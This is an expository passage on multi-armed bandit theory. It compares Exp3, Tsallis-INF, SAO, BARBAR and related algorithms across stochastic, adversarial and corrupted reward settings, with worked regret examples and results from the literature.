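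| Rounds | Exp3, ignoring noise | UCB guarantee | Long-run lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 263 | 921 | 115 |
| 10 million | 2,633 | 1,290 | 161 |
| 1 billion | 26,328 | 1,658 | 207 |

This difference does not show up in the two models' minimax rates. For each T, the worst-case gap is near √(K/T). With two arms, that is about 0.0045 for 100,000 rounds and 0.000045 for a billion. A gap of 0.05 is far from the worst case in a long game, so an algorithm can do badly on it and still have the best possible worst-case rate.

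A higher learning rate would help Exp3 here but weaken its adversarial guarantee. Over 100,000 rounds, raising η to 0.02 increases the bound (ln K)/η + ηTK/2 from 527 to 2,035.

### Tests for randomness and extra exploration

Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins posed the problem in 2012 and proposed an algorithm called SAO. It starts by treating the rewards as stochastic and keeps testing that assumption. One test compares two estimates of an arm's total reward, one based on the plain average of the observed rewards and the other on importance weighting. The two estimates should roughly agree if the rewards come from a fixed distribution, so SAO switches permanently to an adversarial algorithm if they differ too much. SAO's regret is of order (log T)² for stochastic rewards and, up to logarithmic factors, √T for adversarial ones.

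Yevgeny Seldin and Slivkins took the opposite approach in 2014. Their algorithm, EXP3++, starts from Exp3 and adds some exploration of arms that look inferior, so that it can estimate the gaps. This exploration reduces the reward, and the regret bound for stochastic rewards was of order (log T)³. Seldin and Gábor Lugosi reduced this to (log T)² in 2017.

*An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) introduced SAPO, the first algorithm for both settings to reach pseudo-regret of order log T on stochastic rewards. SAPO also tests whether the rewards are stochastic, but logarithmic regret allows only about (log T)/Δ² pulls of an inferior arm, so it has very little data to test with. Any single test has a constant chance of raising a false alarm or missing a real change. SAPO therefore declares an arm non-stochastic only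 after about log T positive tests, which reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 1/T. Against an adversary, its pseudo-regret is of order √(T log T) for a fixed number of arms, a factor of √(log T) above the optimum. It also needs to know T in advance.

### Tsallis-INF: inverse squares instead of exponentials

Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm contains no tests, adds no exploration and does not need to know T. Like Exp3, it keeps an importance-weighted estimate L̂(i) of each arm's total loss. In round t it plays arm i with probability

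4 / ( ηₜ · (L̂(i) − x) )², with ηₜ = 2/√t.

The number x lies below all the estimated totals, and the algorithm chooses it so that the probabilities add up to 1. A few steps of Newton's method are enough to find it. The rule belongs to Audibert and Bubeck's INF family. The other half of the name refers to Tsallis entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. The probabilities p(i) minimise the expected estimated loss minus a reward for spreading,

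Σᵢ p(i)·L̂(i) − (4/ηₜ)·Σᵢ √p(i).

If the usual Shannon entropy replaces the square roots, the same recipe gives exponential weights.

With two arms, let D be the difference between the estimated totals. From the formula, the probability of the worse-looking arm is

1 / ( ηₜD/2 + 1/√q )²,

where q is the probability of the better-looking arm and is close to 1 after a while. If D equals its average, Δt, then ηₜD/2 = Δ√t, and the probability is about 1/(1 + Δ√t)², or roughly 1/(Δ²t) for large t. Each pull of the worse arm costs Δ, so the expected loss in round t is about 1/(Δt), and the total over T rounds is about (ln T)/Δ.

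Exp3 is slow to favour the better arm and then almost stops trying the other one. In the example with a gap of 0.05, again ignoring noise, Exp3 tuned for 100,000 rounds still plays the worse arm with probability 47% after 1,000 rounds, compared with 14% for Tsallis-INF. After 100,000 rounds, the probabilities are about 0.0002% for Exp3 and 0.35% for Tsallis-INF.

Zimmert and Seldin explain why the square root is special. To achieve logarithmic regret, an algorithm should play each inferior arm with probability of order 1/(Δ²t). Exploring more adds too much regret, and exploring less makes the algorithm too likely to settle on the wrong arm. They consider a family of rules in which a power of p(i) replaces the square root. For every power except 1/2, matching this rate of exploration requires a setting that depends on the unknown gaps.

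### A regret bound that contains the regret

The short calculation above replaced noisy estimates with their averages. This omission is serious because an arm chosen with probability 1/(Δ²t) has estimated losses as large as Δ²t, so the noise in its estimated total is of the same order as the difference Δt that the algorithm needs to detect. The proof does not need to show that the estimates are accurate.

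Lee and Orabona (2025), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates*, give a simplified version of the proof, with ηₜ = 1/√t. Let pₜ(i) be the probability of arm i in round t. They show that, for any arm j that we care to leave out, the expected regret against any fixed arm is at most

Σₜ (16/√t) · Σ over i ≠ j of E[ √pₜ(i) ].

The square root comes mainly from the term in the bound that accounts for noisy estimates. In the proof for Exp3, each arm contributes the square of its estimated loss times its probability. For an arm with loss 1 and probability p, the squared estimate is 1/p² with probability p and zero otherwise, so the contribution averages p · (1/p²) · p = 1. An arm that Exp3 almost never plays therefore adds as much to the bound as any other. In the proof for Tsallis-INF, the last factor is p^(3/2) instead of p, so the average is √p and a rarely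 played arm adds little to the bound.

The adversarial guarantee follows directly. The K − 1 probabilities on the right add up to at most 1, so their square roots add up to at most √(K − 1). The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T. The expected regret is therefore at most 32√((K − 1)T) on every table.

For stochastic rewards, let j be the best arm and R the pseudo-regret. We then know exactly what R is:

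R = Σₜ Σ over i ≠ j of Δᵢ · E[ pₜ(i) ].

The proof writes R as 2R − R. It replaces 2R by twice the upper bound and keeps the exact expression for the R that it subtracts:

R ≤ Σₜ Σ over i ≠ j of E[ 32·√(pₜ(i)/t) − Δᵢ·pₜ(i) ].

As pₜ(i) grows from zero, the square root dominates at first, but the subtracted term eventually overtakes it. Whatever the value of pₜ(i), the bracket is at most 256/(Δᵢt). Since the sum of 1/t over T rounds is at most 1 + ln T,

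R ≤ 256 · Σ over i ≠ j of (1 + ln T)/Δᵢ.

Zimmert and Seldin call this property of the regret self-bounding. The argument is even simpler with two arms. The expected number of pulls of the worse arm is then R/Δ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the first bound into R ≤ 16·√(R(1 + ln T)/Δ). Squaring both sides and dividing by R gives the same 256(1 + ln T)/Δ. The upper bound on the regret is high only if the algorithm often plays the worse arm, but the regret limits the number of those pulls. Against a general adversary, the arms have no fixed gaps to link pulls to regret, so only the √T bound remains.

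Francesco Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) states both guarantees with the constants 32 and 256. Lee and Orabona chose them to keep the proof short, and they are far from tight. Zimmert and Seldin obtain much smaller constants by setting ηₜ = 4/√t and using a less noisy estimate, which subtracts 1/2 from the observed loss, divides by the probability, then adds 1/2 back. The table gives the bounds and their values for the example with two arms, a gap of 0.05 and 100,000 rounds.

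| | Stochastic rewards | Adversarial rewards |
|---|---|---|
| *Online Learning* | 256·Σ(1 + ln T)/Δᵢ | 32√((K − 1)T) |
| Value in the example | 64,066 | 10,119 |
| Zimmert and Seldin | Σ(ln T + 3)/Δᵢ + 28K ln T + 1/Δₘᵢₙ + √K + 32 | 2√(KT) + 10K ln T + 16 |
| Value in the example | 988 | 1,141 |

Here Δₘᵢₙ is the smallest gap among the inferior arms. The textbook's stochastic bound is useless in the example because it exceeds 5,000, the most a learner can lose. It takes about 1.6 million rounds for the bound to fall below the loss from always playing the wrong arm. Even with the better constants, the adversarial bound of 1,141 is higher than Exp3's bound of 745, which doesn't require knowing T. For large K and T the order reverses, because Exp3's bound has an extra factor of √(ln K).

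In the long run, Zimmert and Seldin's regret bound for random rewards is at most twice the lower bound when the means are near 1/2. They call this factor of two "arguably a small price for a significant gain in robustness against adversaries". In their experiments with mean losses near 0.5, Tsallis-INF with the less noisy estimates did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling and clearly better than UCB1, Exp3 and EXP3++.

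Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, later reduced the logarithmic factor in the stochastic bound. With two arms, their bound is of order (1/Δ)·ln(TΔ²) once TΔ² is large enough, compared with (ln T)/Δ before. In the example, the logarithm falls from 11.5 to 5.5. The improvement matters most for small gaps. The new bound is of order √T at the gap that makes ln(TΔ²)/Δ largest, while the older bound allows regret of order √(T ln T). Their analysis also covers stochastic rewards that an adversary has partly corrupted.

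### When two arms tie for best

Zimmert and Seldin's proof requires a unique best arm. If two arms tie for best, the proof can leave out only one of them. The other has a gap of zero, so there is nothing to subtract from its term 32·√(pₜ(i)/t), and the sum can grow like √T. It would be strange for the algorithm's actual regret to grow this way, since choosing between two equally good arms adds no regret. Zimmert and Seldin suspected that the problem lay in the proof, and their experiments supported this.

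Shinji Ito proved them right in 2021. He showed that the same algorithm has regret of order Σ(log T)/Δᵢ + K on stochastic bandits with any number of tied best arms, where the sum is over only the inferior arms (reported in Jin, Liu and Luo, 2023, *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits*).

Jin and colleagues extended the result to other ways of rewarding spread-out probabilities, including Shannon entropy, which Exp3 uses. Their version gives each arm its own learning rate, which depends on the probabilities the algorithm gave that arm in earlier rounds. With Shannon entropy, the regret is of order (log T)² for stochastic rewards and √(KT)·log T for adversarial ones. A rule based on Shannon entropy can therefore benefit from easy problems if it adjusts its learning rates during play, though it benefits less than Tsallis-INF.

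Ties still make their bounds larger. The bounds contain Σ 1/Δᵢ plus the number of best arms divided by the smallest nonzero gap. With nine tied best arms and one inferior arm with a gap of 0.1, the sum alone is 10, but the total is 100.

### What no algorithm can achieve against a reactive adversary

Zimmert and Seldin's adversarial guarantee bounds pseudo-regret. Against an oblivious adversary, who fixes the reward table in advance, pseudo-regret equals expected hindsight regret. Against a reactive adversary, bounding pseudo-regret is a weaker guarantee than bounding expected hindsight regret. Auer and Chiang proved that no algorithm can have the stronger guarantee against reactive adversaries and also logarithmic regret on stochastic bandits.

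Their theorem concerns any learner whose pseudo-regret is at most C·(log T)^β, with β < 2, on every stochastic bandit with two arms and a gap of 1/8. Choose any α < 1 and ε > 0. For large enough T, there is a reactive adversary against which the learner's expected hindsight regret is at least

T^(α−ε)/128 − 3√(T log T).

With α = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, the regret is of order T^0.9, close to the worst possible. For oblivious adversaries, the theorem guarantees large regret only with a small probability. On some fixed adversarial problem, the learner's regret is at least T^α/8 − 4√(T log T) with probability at least 1/(16T^ε) − 2/T².

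The proof starts from a stochastic bandit in which arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, and arm 2 gives 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise. Auer and Chiang divide the game into about log T phases. The first has length T^α, and each later phase is three times as long as the one before. To keep its regret low, the learner can play arm 2 only about (log T)^β times in total, so in some phase it plays arm 2 at most about (log T)^(β−1) times in expectation. From the start of that phase, the adversary raises arm 2's probability of giving 1 from 3/8 to 5/8.

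With so few pulls, the learner misses the change for the whole phase with probability at least exp(−c·(log T)^(β−1)) for some constant c. When β is below 2, this bound falls more slowly than any power of T, so it eventually exceeds T^(−ε). If the learner misses the change, it loses about 1/8 per round compared with arm 2. The earlier phases, in which arm 2 was worse, are together at most half as long, so they cannot make up for the loss.

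This does not contradict the √T bound for oblivious adversaries, because regret can be negative. Suppose the change comes halfway through a game of 10,000 rounds. Each arm then earns 5,000 on average, but a learner who switches immediately earns 5,625. Gains this large in most games can offset a large loss in a few.

A reactive adversary can remove these gains. Once the learner has played arm 2 more than about (log T)^(β−1) times in the critical phase, the adversary lowers the arm's reward probability back to 3/8. A learner who notices the earlier increase then gains almost nothing, while one who misses it still takes the full loss. Expected hindsight regret includes this loss in full because it compares the learner with arm 2 in exactly the games where arm 2 turned out best. Pseudo-regret compares the learner with arm 2 in every game, so the many games in which arm 2 did badly offset the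 loss.

The limit β < 2 is also tight. SAO has stochastic regret of order (log T)², and with high probability its hindsight regret against reactive adversaries is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The stronger guarantee therefore adds one more factor of log T to the regret on stochastic bandits.

### Naming the best arm

In best-arm identification with a fixed budget, the learner has T rounds to experiment and must then name one arm. The rewards in those rounds do not count because the learner cares only about which arm is best, for example to use it after a trial has ended.

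An algorithm with low regret is poorly suited to identifying the best arm because it rarely plays the arms that look inferior. In *Does 1/2-Tsallis-INF Also Work Well for Best-Arm Identification?*, Zhan, Han and Zhang (2026) studied the probability of error when Tsallis-INF picks the arm with the lowest estimated total loss. For learning rates of α/√t, with α below 1, this probability falls roughly as t^(−2 + α²μ/4) after t rounds, where μ is the best arm's mean loss. If μ is positive, it cannot fall faster than about t^(−2), so making a trial ten times as long reduces it by a factor of at most about 100. If all arms are played equally often, it falls exponentially with the length of the trial. Zhan and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the error probability of any algorithm with logarithmic regret falls no faster than a power of t.

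A learner who wants only to identify the best arm can explore more, but must still decide how to divide the rounds among the arms. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) compares the best way to divide them when rewards are stochastic with the best way against an oblivious adversary. The paper appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2018 and online in April 2026, with computer-checked proofs of the main results. In the adversarial version, the correct answer is the arm with the highest total reward over all T rounds. An arm's gap is the difference between its total and the highest total, divided by T.

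Against an adversary, choosing arms uniformly at random is already close to the best a learner can do. The learner estimates each arm's total as K times the rewards it observed from that arm, and names the arm with the highest estimate. Let Δ₍₁₎ be the gap between the best arm and the runner-up. The probability of error is at most

K · exp( −3T/(28·H_UNIF) ), with H_UNIF = K/Δ₍₁₎².

With ten arms and a smallest gap of 0.1, H_UNIF is 1,000. The bound is about 5% for 50,000 rounds and 0.02% for 100,000.

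The learner cannot safely neglect any arm, even one that looks poor in the first half of the trial. In the second half, the adversary can give that arm a steady reward and all the others nothing, so that its total ends up very close to the leader's. Whether it finishes just ahead or just behind then depends on its exact rewards in the first half, which the learner can no longer observe. Every learner gives some arm no more than about an equal share of the early rounds, and the adversary can choose that arm. For at least 4,096 arms and long enough trials, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that every learner's error is at least exp(−32T/H_UNIF)/128 on some table with similar gaps, so uniform sampling is optimal apart from the constants in the exponent.

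For stochastic rewards, a learner can do much better by dropping poor arms early. Let Δ₍ₖ₎ be the gap of the k-th best arm, and give the best arm the same gap as the runner-up. The relevant measure of difficulty is then

H_SR = max over k of k/Δ₍ₖ₎².

Algorithms that eliminate arms in stages have an error of about exp(−T/(H_SR·log K)). H_SR is never larger than H_UNIF and can be K/2 times smaller.

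A learner who wants to be robust as well faces a third measure, which lies between these two:

H_BOB = (1/Δ₍₁₎) · max over k of k/Δ₍ₖ₎.

We can derive H_BOB by asking how soon a learner can stop sampling an arm. Suppose an arm falls behind by Δ₍ₖ₎ per round for the first T·Δ₍₁₎/Δ₍ₖ₎ rounds. Its deficit is then T·Δ₍₁₎, as large as the winner's final margin, so this bad start can decide the result even if the arm does well afterwards. If the learner divides these rounds evenly among k arms, it plays the arm about T·Δ₍₁₎/(k·Δ₍ₖ₎) times. Each pull gives evidence of order Δ₍ₖ₎², so the total is of order T·Δ₍₁₎·Δ₍ₖ₎/k. For the arm with the least total evidence, this equals T/H_BOB.

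The table compares the measures for 50 arms with three patterns of gaps, in multiples of 1/Δ₍₁₎².

| Gap of the k-th best arm | H_SR | H_BOB | H_UNIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all arms | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Δ₍₁₎·√(k/2) | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Δ₍₁₎·k, from the third arm on | 2 | 2 | 50 |

When all gaps are equal, uniform sampling works well for both random and adversarial rewards. When the gaps grow in proportion to k, uniform sampling does much worse than a specialised learner, but the lower bound doesn't rule out a robust learner that does as well as the specialised one. In the middle row, the robust problem is five times as hard as the purely stochastic one.

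The lower bound quantifies this tradeoff. For any learner and any long enough trial, there is a stochastic problem such that if the learner's error probability on it is below exp(−2048·T/H_BOB)/64, then its error probability is at least 1/16 on some fixed reward table with similar gaps. The constants are loose, but the result still holds for longer trials. In the middle row, if K is large enough, a learner that achieves the best stochastic rate must fail on some table with probability at least 1/16 when the trial is long enough.

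The proof sets up two situations that such a learner cannot tell apart. In the middle row with Δ₍₁₎ = 0.02, the worst of the 50 arms has a gap of 0.1. In the stochastic situation, one of the apparently poor arms is in fact the best, with a mean slightly above 1/2. In the adversarial situation, the same arm gives low rewards for the first 40% of the trial and then behaves exactly as in the stochastic one. Those low rewards are enough to stop it from being the best arm overall. But the proof chooses an arm whose expected plays during this period make up at most 1.6% of all rounds, so the learner has little evidence of the low rewards. A learner that almost always names this arm in the stochastic situation will therefore wrongly name it too often in the adversarial one.

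Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give an algorithm whose error for stochastic rewards matches the limit set by H_BOB up to logarithmic factors. It ranks the arms by their importance-weighted totals and plays the arm in position r with probability proportional to 1/r. With 50 arms, the current leader gets about 22% of the rounds and the last arm 0.44%, compared with 2% each under uniform sampling. No arm's share becomes very small, so the algorithm keeps an adversarial guarantee, but it needs about 6.4 times as many rounds as uniform sampling to reach the same bound.

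## Random rewards with some tampering

In everyday use, a robust method is one that still works when some of its data are wrong. In the closest bandit problem, each arm has a fixed reward distribution, but an opponent alters some of the rewards. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced this problem with the example of click fraud. An advertising platform learns which advertisements people click on, while a rival's bots run searches that trigger one advertisement and never click on it. Tsallis-INF has one guarantee for purely random rewards and another for arbitrary ones, but those two alone don't show what the platform should expect if bots account for one search in a hundred.

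### Measuring the tampering

In each round, the learner settles on the probabilities with which it will play the arms, and every arm's true reward comes from its own fixed distribution. The adversary sees the probabilities, the true rewards and everything that happened in earlier rounds. It may then replace any of the rewards with other numbers between 0 and 1. Only after that does the learner draw its arm and observe the arm's altered reward. If xₜ(i) is the true reward and x̃ₜ(i) the altered one, the total amount of tampering is

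C = Σₜ maxᵢ |x̃ₜ(i) − xₜ(i)|.

Changing one arm's reward from 1 to 0 in 50 rounds gives C = 50. Changing the other arms' rewards in the same rounds does not increase C, because C adds up only the largest change in each round. With C = 0 the problem is an ordinary stochastic bandit, and with C = T the adversary can produce any table of rewards.

### How a few changes mislead UCB and arm elimination

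Suppose two arms give rewards of 1 or 0 with means 0.6 and 0.4, and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. A learner who always plays the worse arm earns, on average, 2,000 less than one who always plays the better arm.

Active arm elimination, a close relative of UCB, plays all remaining arms in turn. After N pulls of an arm, it builds an interval that extends √(ln T / N) on either side of the arm's average, and it permanently drops an arm once its interval lies entirely below another arm's. If an adversary changes every reward of arm 1 to 0 and every reward of arm 2 to 1, the intervals separate after 37 pulls of each arm, and the algorithm drops arm 1, the better arm. The adversary's changes total only about 44, because many of the rewards already had the value it wanted. Even if it then stops, the learner loses about 1,993 over the whole game.

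UCB never drops an arm for good, but it is no harder to mislead. If an adversary changes every observed reward from arm 1 to 0, the arm's index is just its uncertainty bonus, which falls to 0.43 after 50 pulls. The index of arm 2 stays at about 0.43 or above, so UCB plays arm 1 only about 50 times in 10,000 rounds, and the adversary's changes total about 30. Both algorithms are deterministic, so the adversary always knows which reward to change.

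The blog post *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* describes this weakness as a consequence of achieving logarithmic regret, which requires an algorithm to settle on the good arms quickly.

### Algorithms that do not know C

If the learner knows C, it can repair arm elimination by widening the confidence intervals. Tampering that totals C can shift an average over N pulls by at most C/N, so widening the intervals by that amount is enough. According to Lykouris and colleagues, the regret is then of order C plus the usual logarithmic terms. But the wider intervals increase regret even if nobody tampers with the rewards.

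When the total amount of tampering, C, is unknown, the algorithm runs about log T copies of arm elimination side by side and chooses one at random in each round, picking copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). A copy that runs in one round out of C is exposed to only about one unit of tampering on average, because the adversary cannot tell which copy will be used. This slow copy is reliable but needs about C times as many rounds to decide. When a slow copy drops an arm, all faster copies drop it too, which corrects their mistakes.

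Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the copies with a single algorithm, BARBAR, which never eliminates an arm. It divides the game into epochs of growing length and plays each arm about 1/Δ̂² times per epoch, where Δ̂ is the arm's gap as estimated in the previous epoch. Older data affect these estimates only indirectly, so the effect of any tampering fades. BARBAR's regret contains a term of order KC.

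The factor K comes from how BARBAR sets its epoch lengths. Suppose one arm always gives reward 1 and the others always give 0. An adversary can change the good arm's rewards to 0 for one whole epoch, after which all the arms look equally good. BARBAR's next epoch is then about K times as long, and BARBAR plays every arm equally often in it. The resulting regret is about K − 1 times the total change the adversary made to the rewards. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) removes this factor, up to logarithms. Its algorithm, BARBAT, sets epoch lengths without using the observed rewards and gives the spare rounds to the arm that did best in the previous epoch.

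Zimmert and Seldin showed that Tsallis-INF, which was not designed for tampering, has a regret bound that grows only with the square root of C. The table compares the terms that contain C for a million rounds, with C = 10,000, one best arm, and nine others with a gap of 0.2. It leaves out constants and, for the copies of arm elimination, logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Term that grows with C | Value in the example |
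|---|---|---|
| Copies of arm elimination | KC·Σ 1/Δᵢ | 4,500,000 |
| BARBAR | KC | 100,000 |
| Tsallis-INF | √(C·Σ (ln T)/Δᵢ) | about 2,500 |

A learner can lose at most 200,000 here, so the bound for the copies is useless at this level of tampering. The value for Tsallis-INF is lower than the loss in a simple example from Lykouris and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because they measure regret on different rewards. In the example, two arms have a gap of 1, and an adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so every learner loses C/2, or 5,000 for this amount of tampering.

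### One game, two regrets

With the earlier arms, whose means are 0.6 and 0.4, arm 1 would give a reward of 1 and arm 2 a reward of 0 in 36% of rounds. If the adversary swaps the two rewards in five-ninths of those rounds, or 20% of all rounds, arm 1 appears to have a mean of 0.4 and arm 2 a mean of 0.6. Over 10,000 rounds, C is about 2,000.

Exp3's guarantee holds for every reward table, including the altered one, so its regret on the altered rewards is at most 167. Each pull of arm 1 adds 0.2 to this regret, so Exp3 plays arm 1 at most about 835 times on average. It plays arm 2 in the remaining rounds, at least about 9,165 on average, and each of those pulls loses 0.2 in true reward, for a total loss of at least about 1,833.

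| Learner | Average pulls of arm 1 | Regret on altered rewards | Regret on true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 2 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Exp3, at its guaranteed limit | 835 | 167 | 1,833 |
| A fair coin | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always arm 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

The two regrets add up to 2,000 for every learner, so in this game lower adversarial regret means a larger true loss. A better algorithm would not help, because the learner receives the same observations as in an honest bandit where arm 2 really has a mean of 0.6. Its true losses in the honest and rigged games sum to 2,000, so it must lose at least 1,000, or C/2, in one of them.

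Gupta and colleagues use a similar example to explain how Exp3 can have regret of order √T when every learner's true loss is of order C. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the adversary swaps them in a random half of the rounds. After the swaps, each arm's rewards total about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, and so do any learner's, so there is almost no regret. But in the 5,000 untouched rounds, a learner who picks arms by coin toss earns 2,500 less than the good arm. In the swapped rounds, the tampering makes it earn 2,500 more than that arm, which cancels the loss.

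Research on tampering usually counts true rewards, while adversarial bandit theory counts the rewards the learner observed. Binjolkar, Camilleri and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, warn that the definitions are "subtly different". Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, recommends using altered rewards if the tampering changes what the learner receives, and true rewards if it changes only what the learner sees. For example, if building work next door spoils a restaurant's evenings, the diners have a worse time, so the altered rewards matter. Fake reviews don't change the food, so the true rewards matter. Gupta and colleagues argue that true rewards are the right measure for click fraud and fake reviews, the examples that motivated the model.

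### When one bound implies the other

Tampering changes the learner's total reward, and that of any arm we compare it with, by at most C each. The true and tampered regrets therefore differ by at most 2C, so adding 2C to a bound on either gives a bound on the other. For Exp3 in the two-armed example, if C is 100, the true regret is at most 167 + 200 = 367. Once C exceeds about 916, the converted bound is above 2,000 and no longer excludes any possible value of the regret.

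For Tsallis-INF the conversion works well. Its proof for random rewards relies on the fact that every pull of an inferior arm adds to the regret. With tampering, the regret on altered rewards can fall short of the sum of these losses, but by no more than 2C. In the proof for two arms, the number of inferior pulls then becomes at most (R + 2C)/Δ, where R is the regret on altered rewards, and the inequality for R becomes

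R ≤ 16·√((R + 2C)(1 + ln T)/Δ).

Solving for R gives terms of order (ln T)/Δ and √(C·(ln T)/Δ). The second term is at most the average of C and (ln T)/Δ, so adding 2C gives a true regret of order (ln T)/Δ + C. With K arms, this bound avoids BARBAR's factor K. However, Tsallis-INF's guarantee is for average regret, while Gupta and colleagues also bound the regret of a single run with high probability.

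Converting in the other direction loses more, because a bound of order C on the true regret gives only a bound of order C on the altered regret, where √C is achievable. Ito therefore regards the square-root bound as the stronger result. He also proves that, for K arms with gap Δ, every algorithm has worst-case regret on altered rewards of at least order K/Δ + √(CK/Δ), which is within a factor of about log T of what Tsallis-INF achieves.

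This square root applies only to pseudo-regret. Lykouris and colleagues adapted Auer and Chiang's argument to show that, for any algorithm with logarithmic regret on random rewards, there is some amount of tampering C that causes hindsight regret of order C with constant probability.

As C grows, the bound for Tsallis-INF becomes its ordinary adversarial bound. Masoudian and Seldin derive both from a single calculation, and with two arms the change happens when C is of order ΔT. In the example, ΔT is 2,000, which equals the amount of corruption the adversary used to make the arms trade places.

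Regret would still depend on C if the learner saw every arm's reward after each round. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) finds that the best possible regret in this full-information setting is of order (log K)/Δ + C, whatever the length of the game. The extra observations remove the log T, but they can be corrupted too.

### An adversary who sees the arm first

So far the adversary has had to act before the learner draws its arm. In many frauds it can act afterwards, for example by altering a rating once the platform has shown a particular item. Researchers studying linear bandits, where an arm's mean reward is a linear function of its d known features, call this strong corruption. In this setting, C counts only changes to rewards that the learner observes.

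Strong corruption is especially damaging to algorithms that use importance weighting. Suppose such an algorithm plays an arm with probability 1/100 in each of 10,000 rounds, and an adversary wants to lower the arm's estimated total by 10,000. If the adversary must act before the draw, it has to reduce the arm's reward by 1 in every round, for a total corruption of 10,000. If it can act after the draw, it needs to change the reward only in the 100 or so rounds in which the learner plays the arm. The algorithm divides each observed reward by 1/100, so each reduction of 1 lowers the estimate by 100, and the total corruption is about 100.

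The factor K that BARBAT removed then becomes unavoidable. Suppose one of K arms is better than the others by Δ, and the adversary hides this by lowering that arm's reward by Δ on average whenever the learner plays it. The learner cannot tell the arms apart. It plays some arm in at most 1/K of the rounds, and that arm may be the good one. For every Δ of tampering, the learner then loses Δ in at least K − 1 other rounds. With ten arms and C = 100, the loss can reach about 900 in a long enough game.

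Randomising helps only against an adversary who must act before the algorithm chooses. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for random linear rewards, the smallest achievable extra regret from tampering is of order √d·C against such an adversary, compared with dC under strong corruption. A deterministic algorithm incurs the larger extra regret in both cases, because the adversary can predict its choice.

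Di and Gu (2026) explain in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* why an algorithm designed for arbitrary rewards cannot treat tampering as one more arbitrary change. In their model, one adversary chooses the true rewards and another falsifies the observations after seeing the learner's choice, and regret counts only the true rewards. The adversarial model cannot represent this difference between true and observed rewards, because it treats every observed number as a real reward.

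Their algorithm limits how far any single observation can move an estimate, instead of dividing by the arm's probability. For K arms with d features, its regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors, if the learner knows C. The dC term matches the lower bound, which holds even when the true rewards are random. Handling arbitrary true rewards therefore does not reduce the regret caused by false observations.

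### A factor that multiplies every reward

Rewards can also be partly random and partly arbitrary without anyone falsifying them. In *Bandits with adversarial scaling*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2020) let the mean reward of arm i in round t be qₜ·θ(i), where the quality θ(i) is fixed and an adversary chooses the factor qₜ between 0 and 1 in each round. For an advertisement, θ(i) is its appeal and qₜ is how inclined the current visitor is to click on anything. The same arm is best in every round, though choosing a worse one loses less expected reward when qₜ is small. The learner keeps the rewards it observes, so there is no separate true reward that differs from the observed one.

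Most algorithms with logarithmic regret on random rewards do badly here, even though this looks much milder than tampering. In one of the paper's experiments, qₜ is constant and the arms have small means, 0.005 and 0.001. UCB, arm elimination, EXP3++ and Tsallis-INF all do badly because their bounds are of order (log T)/Δ, and 1/Δ is 250. But the better arm gives a reward five times as often as the other. If we rescale so that its quality is 1, the gap is 0.8, and 1/Δ falls to 1.25. Thompson sampling performs well with small means, though the paper leaves open why.

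A "cold start" defeats Thompson sampling too. The adversary sets qₜ = 0 for an initial period, then qₜ = 1, which gives the arms means of 0.5 and 0.8. With only 25 rounds of zeros, the damage to Thompson sampling was still visible after 30,000 more rounds. A short calculation suggests why. With a uniform prior and about 12 zeros on each arm, a sampled mean has only a 1 in 8,192 chance of exceeding 0.5. If the worse arm's average recovers first and approaches 0.5, Thompson sampling will rarely try the better arm.

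Tsallis-INF has a different problem. Its learning rate falls with the number of rounds, whether or not they contain any information. With a gap of 0.3 and a rate of 2/√t, and ignoring noise, it normally takes about 11 rounds to reduce the worse arm's share to 22%. After ten million empty rounds, the length of the cold start in another of the experiments, the same reduction takes about 10,500 rounds, even if the estimated totals are still equal when the real rewards begin. The adversarial guarantee still holds but is of little use here, because its leading term, 2√(KT), is already about 8,900 before the learner could have had any regret.

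Two algorithms, AAEAS and BROAD, pass both tests. AAEAS, a version of arm elimination that Lykouris and colleagues designed for this model, picks at random among the remaining arms and bases its confidence intervals on the total reward collected so far rather than the number of pulls. BROAD, which Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo published in 2018 as a best-of-both-worlds algorithm, belongs to the same family as Tsallis-INF but lowers its learning rate only as rewards come in, so a round with no reward changes nothing. Both have logarithmic regret in terms of the rescaled gaps, whatever factors the adversary chooses, although the bound for AAEAS is larger by a factor of K.

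On ordinary random rewards with means of 0.5 and 0.8, BROAD performed about as well as UCB and Tsallis-INF, while AAEAS did notably worse. Thompson sampling outperformed all four, although 25 empty rounds were enough to make it perform badly.

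## The best arm changes halfway

With tampering or scaling, the same arm stays best throughout. In many applications the best arm changes, as when people respond to an advertisement for gym membership in January but ignore it in July. The adversarial model allows rewards to change at any time, but its regret still compares the learner with one arm played throughout, and that arm may do badly too. Lattimore and Szepesvári call it a "common misconception" that adversarial bandits are suited to such problems.

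### A guarantee that a coin can match

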